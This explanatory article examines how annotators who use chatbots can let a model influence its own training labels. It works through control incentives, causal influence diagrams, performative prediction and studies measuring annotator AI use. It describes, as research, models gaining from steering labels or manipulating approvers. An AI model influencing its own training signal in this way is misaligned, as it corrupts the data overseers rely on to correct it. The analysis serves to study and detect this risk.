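# When AI-assisted labeling lets a model influence its own training labels

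## How can an annotator's AI assistant link a model to its own labels?

Annotators write training data for AI systems, and the answers they write are called labels. In AI-assisted labeling, they use an AI system, often an ordinary chatbot, to help with this work. A model in training learns by comparing its output with the labels. If the annotator's assistant is that same model, or depends on it in some way, the model's output may influence the labels it learns from.

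The practice is part of supervised learning, the standard method of training a model on questions paired with answers. Suppose a company is training a model to answer factual questions and pays an annotator to write the correct answer to each question. One question is "Which is the longest river in the world?" Most reference works give the Nile, though some researchers argue for the Amazon. The annotator looks it up and writes "the Nile" as the label.

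The model receives the same question and assigns probabilities to the possible answers, say 10 percent to the Nile and 90 percent to the Amazon. A formula then uses these probabilities and the label to calculate the loss, a single number that is high when the model gave the label a low probability. The usual formula for language models is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the label's probability. Here the label is "the Nile", so the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If the label were "the Amazon", the loss would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.1.

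Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to lower the average loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) expresses this as a search for the parameters θ that minimise the expected value of ℓ(z; θ), where ℓ is the loss and z is a question together with its label, drawn from some distribution D. In this standard form, θ appears in the loss but not in D. The true answer to a question, such as the actual length of the Nile, appears in neither the loss nor D. The model does well by matching the label, and the label's accuracy depends on the process that produced it.

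### The assumption that labels are independent

This set-up assumes that the label would have been the same whatever the model answered. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes the prevailing approach to supervised learning as one in which inputs and labels come from a fixed distribution, unaffected by attempts to predict one from the other. Label independence is the part that matters here, and it holds when none of the model's outputs causally affects the label the model is scored against in training.

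Developers seldom state the condition. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post on oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), describes it as "usually taken for granted". According to the post, the system's answer should stay isolated until scoring, so that it cannot affect how anyone produces the label. Annotators may read the question before labeling, but not the system's answer.

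In the discussion below the post, Alex Turner objected that nobody can simply assume independence, because some physical system always produces the loss and a capable model might tamper with it. The reply was that the risk seems a lot smaller if a protected system stores the answer and a simple calculation compares it with a label that people wrote separately. That seems right when people do write the labels separately, but assisted labeling removes that separation. An annotator with a web browser is then enough to link the model to its own labels, without any tampering.

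### Why a predictor can gain from changing the outcome

When a predictor's output affects the outcome, its loss can fall either because the prediction moves towards the outcome or because the outcome moves towards the prediction. Researchers study such cases under the name performative prediction. Some of these predictions are self-defeating. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation app sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road jams. Other predictions are self-fulfilling, such as when a lender who expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

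*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a numerical example of a self-fulfilling forecast. In its simulated market, a company's profit is 70 percent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, which makes the forecast wrong. A forecast of 10.5 comes out exactly right (4.2 plus 6.3). So if a developer scores the forecaster's accuracy against the profit after publication, the best forecast is 10.5, even though the company would otherwise have made 6.

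Where the outcome is uncertain, a predictor can also gain by making the world easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for the readers' reactions, a published forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent matches the resulting probability of a run, so all three forecasts are honest. With cross-entropy as the loss, the expected loss is about 0.67 for the 60 percent forecast and about 0.33 for each of the other two. The predictor therefore gains by steering the bank towards near-safety or near-collapse, and it gains equally from either.

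Scoring can also reward dishonest forecasts. Under the same formula, a forecast of 95 percent raises the real chance of a run to about 93 percent, and its expected loss is about 0.26, lower than for the accurate forecast of 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the resulting probabilities. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that scoring rules designed to reward honest forecasts can reward manipulation when forecasts influence events.

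Labeling differs from banking in that an annotator who copies a model's answer about a river's length changes the training example but not the river. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions that affect the sample a model learns from, the wider population, or both. It describes a worst case in which "the population negates predictions, while the sample deceptively fulfills them". An answer key that a model has influenced can mislead in a similar way, because the model's loss on it may be low even if the answers are false.

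### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects that includes a decision-maker. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use three kinds of node:

- a decision node, for what the agent chooses
- a utility node, for the quantity the agent is trying to maximise
- chance nodes, for everything else.

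An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. Arrows into a decision node show what information the agent has when it chooses.

The running example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake (the decision) to improve the user's fitness (the utility). Physical activity is a chance node that affects both fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker, and the system can observe only the step count. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as the one from physical activity to step count, to the recommendation, to fitness. No directed path leads from fitness back to the step count.

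*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) says a diagram should have a directed path from X to Y if, and only if, an outside intervention that changed X could affect Y. For labeling, this means there should be a path from the model's output to the label if, and only if, intervening on the output alone could change the label.

In a diagram of a model in training, the model's answer is the decision and the loss, with its sign reversed, is the utility. This does not assume that the model has desires. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", which is useful if treating the system as an optimiser predicts its behaviour.

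They then draw supervised learning as a diagram with a question, an answer, a label and a reward. The system sees the question and gives an answer, and the reward depends on how the answer compares with the label. The diagram has no arrow from the answer to the label, because whoever produced the labels did so independently of the system. The system can therefore get a higher reward only by giving an answer that matches the label more closely.

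Their diagram of self-fulfilling prophecies includes the missing arrow, which runs from the answer to the state of the world. That state now serves as the label and determines the reward. Their example is an online system for predicting stock prices, where the label is set only after people have traded on the prediction. Suppose the system predicts that a company's stock will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system receives full reward for accuracy. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify the same difference using statistics. Their causal graph differs from the traditional one only by an added arrow from the prediction to the outcome.

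The important factor in these diagrams is how the labels arise during training. After a model's release, many people may act on its answers and make some of them come true. But if the training labels were independent, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues expect the model to keep acting as if its answers had no effect on the outcome. The worry here is that a developer may believe the labels are independent when they are not.

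### How an annotator adds the arrow

In the stock-price example, the arrow follows from the way the developer collects labels. An annotator can add one without the developer changing anything.

The developer's process for the longest-river question matches the supervised learning diagram, in which the annotator sees the question and writes a label without ever seeing the model's answer. This time, though, the annotator is in a hurry and asks the company's chatbot in another tab. The chatbot, which runs on the model in training, replies "the Amazon", and the annotator copies that into the form. The loss on this question is now about 0.1, whereas it would have been 2.3 if the annotator had done their own research. The training code and loss formula are unchanged, but the diagram no longer describes the process, and the developer may not know.

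Some annotators use chatbots even when the rules forbid it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that multiple contractors working to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. One, who had turned to AI for "a little boost", showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models on projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so. According to an internal document, reviewers who check other contractors' work should avoid AI detection tools as unreliable and judge by the overall pattern instead.

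HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from New Scientist, describes a worker who first used AI to check her work against the project guidelines and later found it easier to run everything through a language model.

These accounts show people bringing an assistant into the work. That alone does not connect the trained model to its labels. The full chain from the trained model's output, through the assistant and the annotator, to the label and so to the loss is the label path, and it has three links that can fail:

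- Model to assistant. A change in the trained model's output has to be able to change what the assistant tells the annotator. This link is plainest when the assistant is the trained model. If the annotator opens an unrelated company's chatbot, it may still reply "the Amazon" because both models learned from similar web pages, but then the label agrees with the trained model without depending on it.
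- Assistant to annotator. The reply has to be able to change what the annotator writes. An annotator who reads "the Amazon", checks an atlas and writes "the Nile" regardless has broken the link for that question. On subjective tasks, at least, the link can be strong: Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that annotators readily took up a language model's suggestions.
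- Label to loss. The label has to enter the training of the model whose output influenced it. It does not if a reviewer throws it out, if other annotators outvote it, or if the company uses it only to train some other system.

All three links must hold for the same label. A developer who finds that annotators copy from chatbots has evidence about the middle link, but still needs to know which chatbot they used and where the labels went. Breaking any one link completely stops the model from influencing its own training labels in this way.

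There may be other links between a model and its labels. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that it is hard to list every way a prediction can affect its own outcome. Its examples include the reactions of the people who asked for the prediction, and other AI systems that try to predict what the first system will say. An annotator who reads the trained model's reply fits the first example. An assistant that anticipates the trained model's answers would fit the second, and the annotator would never have to open the trained model.

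The comparison with stock prices is also loose. In the stock example, the same answer moves the market and is then scored. In assisted labeling, the reply in the annotator's chat window and the answer that training later scores are separate outputs, which may come weeks apart and from different versions of the model. The label path can still exist, because the earlier output has affected the label for the later one, but treating the two as one decision requires an argument about which weights produced each.

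Even if every link is in place, training may not exploit the path. The diagrams describe an agent that knows how its situation is arranged and chooses the best answer for it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that how an actual system behaves depends on details such as the training algorithm. An algorithm that treats the label "the Amazon" as fixed can adjust the model towards it without calculating that a different reply in the chat window would have produced a different label.

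## What separates control over a label from correlation with it?

A model can match its labels equally often whether or not it influences them. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to change the model's answer and see whether the label changes with it.

In one example, a question has two possible answers, 1 and 0. The annotator asks an assistant, and the label repeats the assistant's answer with probability 0.4, the adoption rate. Otherwise the annotator ignores the assistant and answers 1 with probability 0.7. The trained model answers 1.

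Suppose the assistant is the trained model, so the annotator also sees answer 1. The label is then 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, and the model matches it 82 percent of the time. If the assistant is instead an unrelated model that always outputs 1, the trained model still matches the label 82 percent of the time, by the same calculation.

Changing the trained model's answer to 0 affects the label only if that model is the assistant. In that case, the annotator sees 0 instead of 1, and the chance of label 1 falls from 82 percent to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent. If the assistant is the unrelated model, the annotator still sees 1, and the chance stays at 82 percent.

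### How a common cause can look like control

The unrelated model may output 1 for the same reason as the trained model, perhaps because both learned from the same web pages. The web pages are then a common cause, a factor that makes two things agree although neither affects the other. In a causal diagram, one chain of arrows runs from the web pages to the trained model's answer, and another runs from the web pages through the unrelated model and the annotator to the label. No directed path leads from the trained model's answer to the label.

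A common cause can produce the same records as control. Suppose the web pages favour answer 1 on half of a large set of questions and answer 0 on the rest, and both models always answer as the web pages do. The annotator behaves as before. The label is 1 on 82 percent of the questions where the trained model answers 1, and on 42 percent of those where it answers 0. A developer would find the same two percentages if the annotator had consulted the trained model itself. Collecting more records would not distinguish the two arrangements, which differ only in what happens when someone changes the trained model's answer to a given question.

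### The definition of a control incentive

The standard definition comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. It concerns an agent that makes a decision D to maximise a utility U, and some other variable X, such as a label. A policy is a rule for choosing D from whatever the agent observes, written pa^D. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given those observations, if every optimal policy π* satisfies

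`E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa^D]`

The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility under the optimal policy. The left-hand side is its expected utility if X took the value it would have had under some other decision, d, while the agent's actual decision still affected utility in every other way. If the two sides differ, the agent's expected utility depends on how its decision affects X.

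U_{X_d} is a nested counterfactual, one hypothetical placed inside another. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. This may affect students' test results both directly and by lowering attendance. The nested counterfactual is the test result if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell as though it were online. It isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through attendance, which statisticians call the natural indirect effect.

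The 2021 definition does not specify which alternative decision d to use. The earlier version by Carey and colleagues requires only that, for each optimal policy, the two sides differ for at least one alternative decision and at least one set of observations that can occur.

In the labeling example, the utility is 1 if the model's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility is the match rate. Answer 1 is optimal whichever assistant the annotator uses, so the alternative decision is 0.

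- If the assistant is the trained model, the right-hand side is 0.82. For the left-hand side, training still scores answer 1, but the label comes out as though the annotator had seen 0. The label is then 1 with probability 0.42, so the left-hand side is 0.42. The two sides differ by 0.40, and there is a control incentive on the label.
- If the assistant is the unrelated model, the label comes out the same whatever the trained model answers. Both sides are 0.82, and there is no control incentive.

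The gap of 0.40 equals the adoption rate because the annotator's own preference for answer 1 contributes the same amount to both sides and cancels out. The gap is larger than what the model would lose by actually switching to 0, because training would then score the answer 0 as well, and the match rate would fall only from 82 to 58 percent.

The definition uses "not equal" rather than "greater than", so it also covers influence that hurts the model. Suppose an annotator distrusts the model, contradicts it 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives answer 1 with probability 0.9. The model's best answer is still 1, which matches the label 54 percent of the time. If the label were generated as if the model had said 0, answer 1 would match 94 percent of the time. The model's influence over the label lowers its match rate by 40 percentage points, and the definition still counts this as a control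 incentive.

### What the graph can rule out

A developer often knows roughly which variables affect which, but none of the probabilities. Theorem 18 of Everitt and colleagues covers this case: a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node.

The proof that the path is necessary has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to X, X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not affect the utility. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal.

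*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) proves the converse by building an example for any diagram with such a path. The decision is 0 or 1, and every variable along the path copies the one before it, so the utility equals the decision and the best decision is 1. If X took the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would drop from 1 to 0.

For assisted labeling, the theorem means that a complete label path admits control incentives on the assistant's reply, what the annotator writes, and the label, since all three lie on that path. If the assistant is unrelated to the model, the first link is missing and the theorem rules out these incentives, no matter how closely the model and the labels agree.

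A diagram admits a control incentive if at least one set of probabilities consistent with it would produce the incentive, but the actual probabilities may not. For example, an annotator might repeat the assistant's answer 20 percent of the time, contradict it 20 percent of the time and, the rest of the time, give answer 1 with probability 0.7. The label is then 1 with probability 0.62 whichever answer the annotator sees, so there is no control incentive, even though the assistant's reply changes many individual labels. Label independence is the stricter condition because it fails if the model's output affects any label, even when the effects cancel out on average.

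Carey points out that the graph can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one is present. Nobody has yet established how often incentives are present when the graph allows them. He suggests it may be possible to prove that they almost always are, by analogy with a result about statistical dependence. That seems plausible for labeling, because an exact cancellation like the one above would be a coincidence.

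The arrows also have to describe real causes. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which X copies the decision D, and the utility is either X + D or 2D. Both versions produce identical data under every policy, but X affects the utility only in the first, so only the first has a control incentive on X. Developers rarely face this problem with labels, because they can see in the training code that the label enters the loss. They are usually unsure whether the model's output reaches the label, and they can settle that by changing the output.

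### Value of information and value of control

Two older concepts from decision theory are easy to confuse with a control incentive. A variable has value of information if the agent could increase its expected utility by observing the variable before deciding. It has value of control if the agent could do so by setting the variable directly.

Value of information does not require influence. If the assistant is the unrelated model, the trained model can match the label at most 82 percent of the time. If it could see the label first, it would match every time, a gain of 18 points. Seeing the assistant's answer can also help, as in the example with two halves. If the trained model could not tell which half a question came from, always answering 1 would match the label 62 percent of the time, and copying the assistant's answer would match it 70 percent of the time. Copying improves the model's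 predictions without changing the labels.

If the labeling assistant is also the model being trained, the label's value of information is undefined. Everitt and colleagues define the concept only for variables that the decision does not affect. Here the model's answer helps determine the label, so the model cannot consult the label before answering.

Value of control is the same whichever assistant the annotator uses, because a model that could set the label to 1 would always match it and gain 18 points. In the causal graph, value of control requires a path from X to the utility (after deleting arrows from observations that cannot help the agent), but it does not require a path from the decision to X. Carey and colleagues object that it therefore overstates the incentives that shape behaviour. A chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even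 if none of its moves could bring that about.

| | Assistant is the trained model | Assistant is an unrelated model that always says 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate if the trained model answers 1 | 82% | 82% |
| Match rate if the trained model answers 0 | 58% | 18% |
| Chance of label 1 after the switch to 0 | 42% | 82% |
| Label's value of information | Undefined | 18 points |
| Label's value of control | 18 points | 18 points |
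| Gap in the control incentive definition | 40 points | None |

### When control changes the best answer

In the first example, the model's best answer is 1 even without influence, because unaided annotators prefer it by 70 to 30. The control incentive raises the model's score but gives it no reason to answer differently. It would give the model a reason if annotators accepted some answers more readily than others.

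Suppose unaided annotators favour answer 1 by only 55 to 45. They repeat answer 1 with probability 0.3 when the assistant gives it, perhaps because it looks odd or needs checking. They repeat answer 0 with probability 0.8. If the assistant is the trained model, then:

- answer 1 matches with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.685
- answer 0 matches with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.89.

If the labels were independent, the model would do best to answer 1, as most annotators would. The label path makes 0 the best answer instead, even though most annotators working alone would have rejected it. The control incentive is also larger than before. If training scored answer 0 against the label the annotator would have given after seeing 1, the match rate would be 31.5 percent instead of 89 percent, a gap of 57.5 points.

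The flip depends on the difference between the two adoption rates. If annotators repeated both answers equally often, their own preference would decide the remaining cases, and answer 1 would stay ahead at any adoption rate below 100 percent. If they repeat answer 1 only 30 percent of the time, answer 0 takes the lead once they repeat answer 0 more than about 43 percent of the time. A developer can therefore learn from an average adoption rate that the labels have moved towards the model's answers, but needs a separate rate for each kind of answer to learn whether the path favours a different answer.

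### What counts as the decision

Both examples treat the model's answer as a single decision. But the chat reply that the annotator reads and the answer that training later scores are separate outputs, so the result depends on which of them the diagram treats as the decision.

If the decision is the scored answer alone, the label already exists when the model answers, so no arrow leads from the answer to the label and there is no control incentive. A path to the label does exist if the decision is the chat reply. In the first example, when the later scored answer is 1, the label matches it 82 percent of the time after a reply of 1 but only 42 percent after a reply of 0.

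The decision can also be the whole policy, the rule that produces all of the model's outputs. Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram with one decision can represent supervised learning, and also the choice of a policy in multi-step settings. The policy then determines both the reply and the scored answer, and a path runs from the policy through the reply to the label. With the adoption rates from the second example, the best policy replies 0 and answers 0.

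Annotators may also consult an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Suppose they consult a checkpoint in March, and the developer trains the model on their labels in April. Nothing the April weights produce can change what the annotators read in March. A diagram therefore has a path through the labels to the April loss if the decision is the March checkpoint's replies, but not if the decision is the April weights. Calling this path an incentive for the March checkpoint assumes that something chose its replies in order to lower the April loss.

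*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers does, because they would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Under this definition, the reinforcement learning training process is also an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer adapts once training has ended.

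For labeling, this suggests looking at the whole policy, because that is what the training process selects. In the second example, suppose annotators began to repeat either answer half the time. If they began before training, the best answer would change from 0 to 1, and a training process that optimised over the label path would produce a different model. If they began after training, the finished model would keep answering 0. Whether ordinary training does optimise over the label path is a separate question about the learning algorithm.

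The choice of which decision to analyse can also hide a real effect. Carey describes a system that uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole system as an agent maximising reward, the agent has a control incentive on the future state of its environment. If it treats only the final step as the agent, and the estimate as that agent's utility, the incentive disappears and the effect on the future becomes a side effect. The physical system is the same in both diagrams, and any harmful influence may be just as well tuned to earning reward, so the absence of a control incentive is reassuring only to the extent that there are good reasons for drawing the diagram that way.

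Sometimes, though, removing a later reward from an agent's utility reflects a real change in training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each action only on its immediate reward and on an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while an agent trained this way has one only on the current state, reward and approval. A chat model trained this way would have no control incentive on a label whose loss arrives later, although its reply could still change the label. The paper acknowledges that the agent would still have an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

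If a diagram contains several decisions, the incentive at one can depend on what is chosen at another. Carey gives the example of a lock that opens only when both digits are 9. The agent has a control incentive on the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second digit is. Similarly, if the later version of the model chose its scored answers by tossing a coin, it would match half of the labels however the earlier replies had influenced them, so the model would have had no control incentive on the labels when it wrote those replies.

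### Strength, hidden causes and changing habits

One limit Everitt and colleagues state is that the graph does not show the relative strength of different incentives. Adoption rates of 1 percent and 90 percent produce the same arrows, and both satisfy the definition, which requires only that the two sides differ. Developers who have measured how annotators respond can calculate the size of the gap directly, as in the examples here, so they have little need for the graph.

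The analysis also requires knowledge of the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues think this is often manageable, because many causal relationships follow from how developers design an agent and its objective. Assisted labeling is harder because an annotator can add a causal link by using a chatbot without telling anyone.

Finally, relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a causal diagram. An annotator might consult the assistant only when stuck, trust it more after a few good answers, and then switch to another company's chatbot halfway through the project. A single fixed diagram has to include the path from the model to its labels for all of this work or for none of it. Carey suggests that a probability tree, which branches at each event and can have different causal relationships on each branch, may suit such cases better.

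Another difficulty Carey raises is that the definition compares events from different hypothetical worlds. Without further assumptions, nobody can observe a user's clicks on one post given the opinions they would have formed after seeing another. Labels are easier because the match depends only on the scored answer and the label. A developer can show the alternative answer to a random group of annotators and compare their labels with the original answer. The match rate estimates the left-hand side of the definition.

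### Intention and side effects

A control incentive shows that influence over the label affects the model's score, but not that the model chooses one answer over another because of that influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention to capture such reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were sure of getting it anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

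This definition can give a different result from the control incentive. In the second labeling example, the model answers 0. Suppose the label were guaranteed to come out as though the annotator had seen 0, even if the model answered 1. If a single answer is both shown to the annotator and scored, answering 1 would then match the label only 11 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for answering 0. The guarantee does not make 1 as good as 0, so the model does not count as intending the label, despite the gap of 57.5 points. The model does count as intending the label if the policy chooses the reply shown to the annotator and the scored answer separately. Replying 1 and then answering 0 matches 31.5 percent of the time without the guarantee and would match 89 percent of the time with it, so the only reason for replying 0 is its effect on the label.

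Carey calls this additive intent and adds a subtractive version, which he considers closer to a control incentive. There is subtractive intent if the best policy would no longer beat the alternative without its influence over a variable. The second example meets this test, because answer 0 without its influence matches 31.5 percent of the time, while answer 1 with its own influence matches 68.5 percent. A weaker influence can fail it. With an adoption rate of 0.2 and unaided annotators who choose answer 1 90 percent of the time, answer 1 matches 92 percent of the time, or 72 percent without its influence, and answer 0 matches 28 percent. The control incentive is 20 points, but there is no subtractive intent, because answer 1 would still match more often than answer 0 without its influence.

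Both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as a control incentive, so we can distinguish them only by using the probabilities. Intent also depends on the agent's beliefs, whereas a control incentive depends on the actual arrangement. A model with no information about how annotators work could have a control incentive on its labels without intending to influence them.

A model can influence labels without affecting its own score. If a company uses the labels only to train another system, the first model may have changed them, but they never enter its own loss. Carey defines impact incentives to cover side effects as well as useful influence. A diagram admits an impact incentive when the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even if no path connects the variable to the utility. A developer could correctly find no control incentive here and still pass on labels that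 the model had distorted.

Because a system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test: guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. They told OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 advised the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the message added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, and the researchers concluded that it had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

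They also report a case where the test goes wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of intention when the message telling the model that the outcome is already secured also gives it other new information.

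## How much of an assistant's answer ends up in the label?

The labeling examples so far assumed an adoption rate, such as 0.4. Researchers can measure the real rate, but counting how often labels match the assistant's answers would overstate it, because annotators working alone would sometimes have written the same answer.

Suppose annotators who see no suggestion give the assistant's answer 50 percent of the time, and those who see one do so 80 percent of the time. If those who ignore the suggestion answer as they would have alone, the adoption rate a satisfies 0.8 = a + (1 − a) × 0.5, so a is 0.6. In general, a = (m − b)/(1 − b), where m is the match rate with the suggestion and b is the match rate without it.

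*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model of a worker. With probability p the worker reports their own judgement, and otherwise they do something unrelated to it, such as copying a language model. If the worker copies in those other cases, the adoption rate is 1 − p. The paper also describes a more calculating worker, who answers "yes" if either their own judgement or the language model's answer is "yes", and so adopts every "yes" from the language model but never a "no".

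Measuring a separate adoption rate for each answer takes three random groups of annotators: one that sees no suggestion, one that sees answer 1 and one that sees answer 0. In the earlier example where annotators accepted answer 0 more readily, these groups would choose answer 1 in 55, 68.5 and 11 percent of cases, respectively. The rise from 55 to 68.5 implies an adoption rate of 0.3 for answer 1, and the fall from 55 to 11 implies a rate of 0.8 for answer 0.

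### How often annotators use AI

An adoption rate matters only if annotators consult an assistant. A well-known early estimate of how many do comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023). The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier version of the task and on summaries by ChatGPT, and it told the two apart with 99 percent accuracy. It then flagged 21 of 46 new summaries (46 percent) as ChatGPT's at the usual threshold and 15 (33 percent) at a much stricter one.

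Keystroke logs supported the estimate. Workers pasted text into all 15 summaries flagged at the stricter threshold, and the classifier flagged none of the five that workers typed in full. But the sample was small, and the confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20 to 61 percent. The researchers also deliberately chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

More recent figures depend heavily on where annotators are recruited. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They counted participants as suspected AI users if their pattern of copying and pasting suggested they had used a chatbot, or if they admitted using one. They flagged 8 percent of 50 participants from Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, and 83.7 percent of 49 from Mechanical Turk.

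The Prolific figure was 2 percent for a ten-minute version of the survey, and zero when the instructions asked people not to use AI. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect coordinated accounts, since about 41 percent of those participants had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI, so all of these figures are estimates of suspected use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions, well above 8 percent.

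Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, and of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 reported seeing AI-generated responses. This figure counts researchers who noticed AI use, so it is weak evidence of how many workers used it. Many of the 44 treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI, for example, but Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer than other participants (a median of about 10 minutes against 6). That difference was not statistically significant.

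Whether such answers reach a training set depends partly on what researchers do after noticing them. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-generated responses, 57 percent excluded at least some of them, but 14 percent reported keeping some without special treatment.

For paid AI-training work, the evidence consists of workers' accounts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays Cox's interviews, so it isn't separate evidence, but it gives some idea of scale. One contractor said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". According to an internal document, some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Nobody in these accounts gives a number of dismissals, and such a count would leave out people who weren't caught.

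Many AI trainers may be using chatbots against the rules. One trainer quoted by HuffPost Greece said that only the most careless get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid its usual style. Another had used AI this way himself before his employer promoted him to catch others doing it. His team checked screenshots taken at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab.

All of these methods work best when the label is a piece of writing. But contractors who improve chatbots often rate answers instead, and they can read a chatbot's verdict and click the same rating without pasting anything. A low rate of pasting therefore doesn't show that ratings are independent of AI. Zhang and colleagues point out that tools for detecting AI-written text don't suit multiple-choice labels, which contain too little text to classify.

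Researchers also can't tell from counts of AI use how it affected the labels, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users gave different answers from other participants on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions. They also did worse on a simple comprehension question (67 percent correct, against 91 percent), even though every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. Perhaps they pasted AI text into the open-ended questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. Researchers have to control who sees an assistant's answers if they want to separate its effect from the habits of its users.

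### Full answers, pre-filled labels and critiques

The type of assistance affects how an annotator adopts the assistant's answer and how a developer can measure that adoption. An annotator who asks a chatbot for a full answer has to copy it to use it as the label. A pre-filled label already contains the assistant's choice, which stays unless the annotator changes it.

A critique comments on an answer but may not propose a label, so annotators may have no label to repeat. Researchers must measure its influence differently, for instance by comparing how often annotators revise their labels after reading a critique with how often they do so after a second look without one.

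Annotators can also move between these forms. The worker in HuffPost Greece's account who began by checking her work with AI was in effect asking for critiques. She now uses one language model to help write a scenario and another to help produce the accompanying files. Asking her only whether she had used AI would not reveal that change, or that two models had contributed to the same item.

### How far suggestions move labels

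Schroeder and colleagues tested official suggestions in an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. They read excerpts from community conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, and chose which of 20 tags applied to each. One tag was "Family & Friends", as a reason for getting vaccinated. Five people tagged each of 200 excerpts.

A control group saw no suggestions. In the other conditions, annotators saw:

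- a list of suggested tags from OpenAI's model GPT-4
- the same list with a note that the suggestions came from AI
- the same suggestions already highlighted in the form.

The researchers repeated the plain list with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and again with GPT-4 on a set of conversations from Boston.

The main measure was the proportion of GPT-4's tags that the human group also chose by majority vote. Unassisted annotators chose 40 percent of them, while annotators who saw suggestions chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on the format. The last column below applies the adoption rate formula to these results, treating each group of five as a single annotator.

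| Votes needed for a tag | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions | Implied adoption rate of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 0.68–0.78 |
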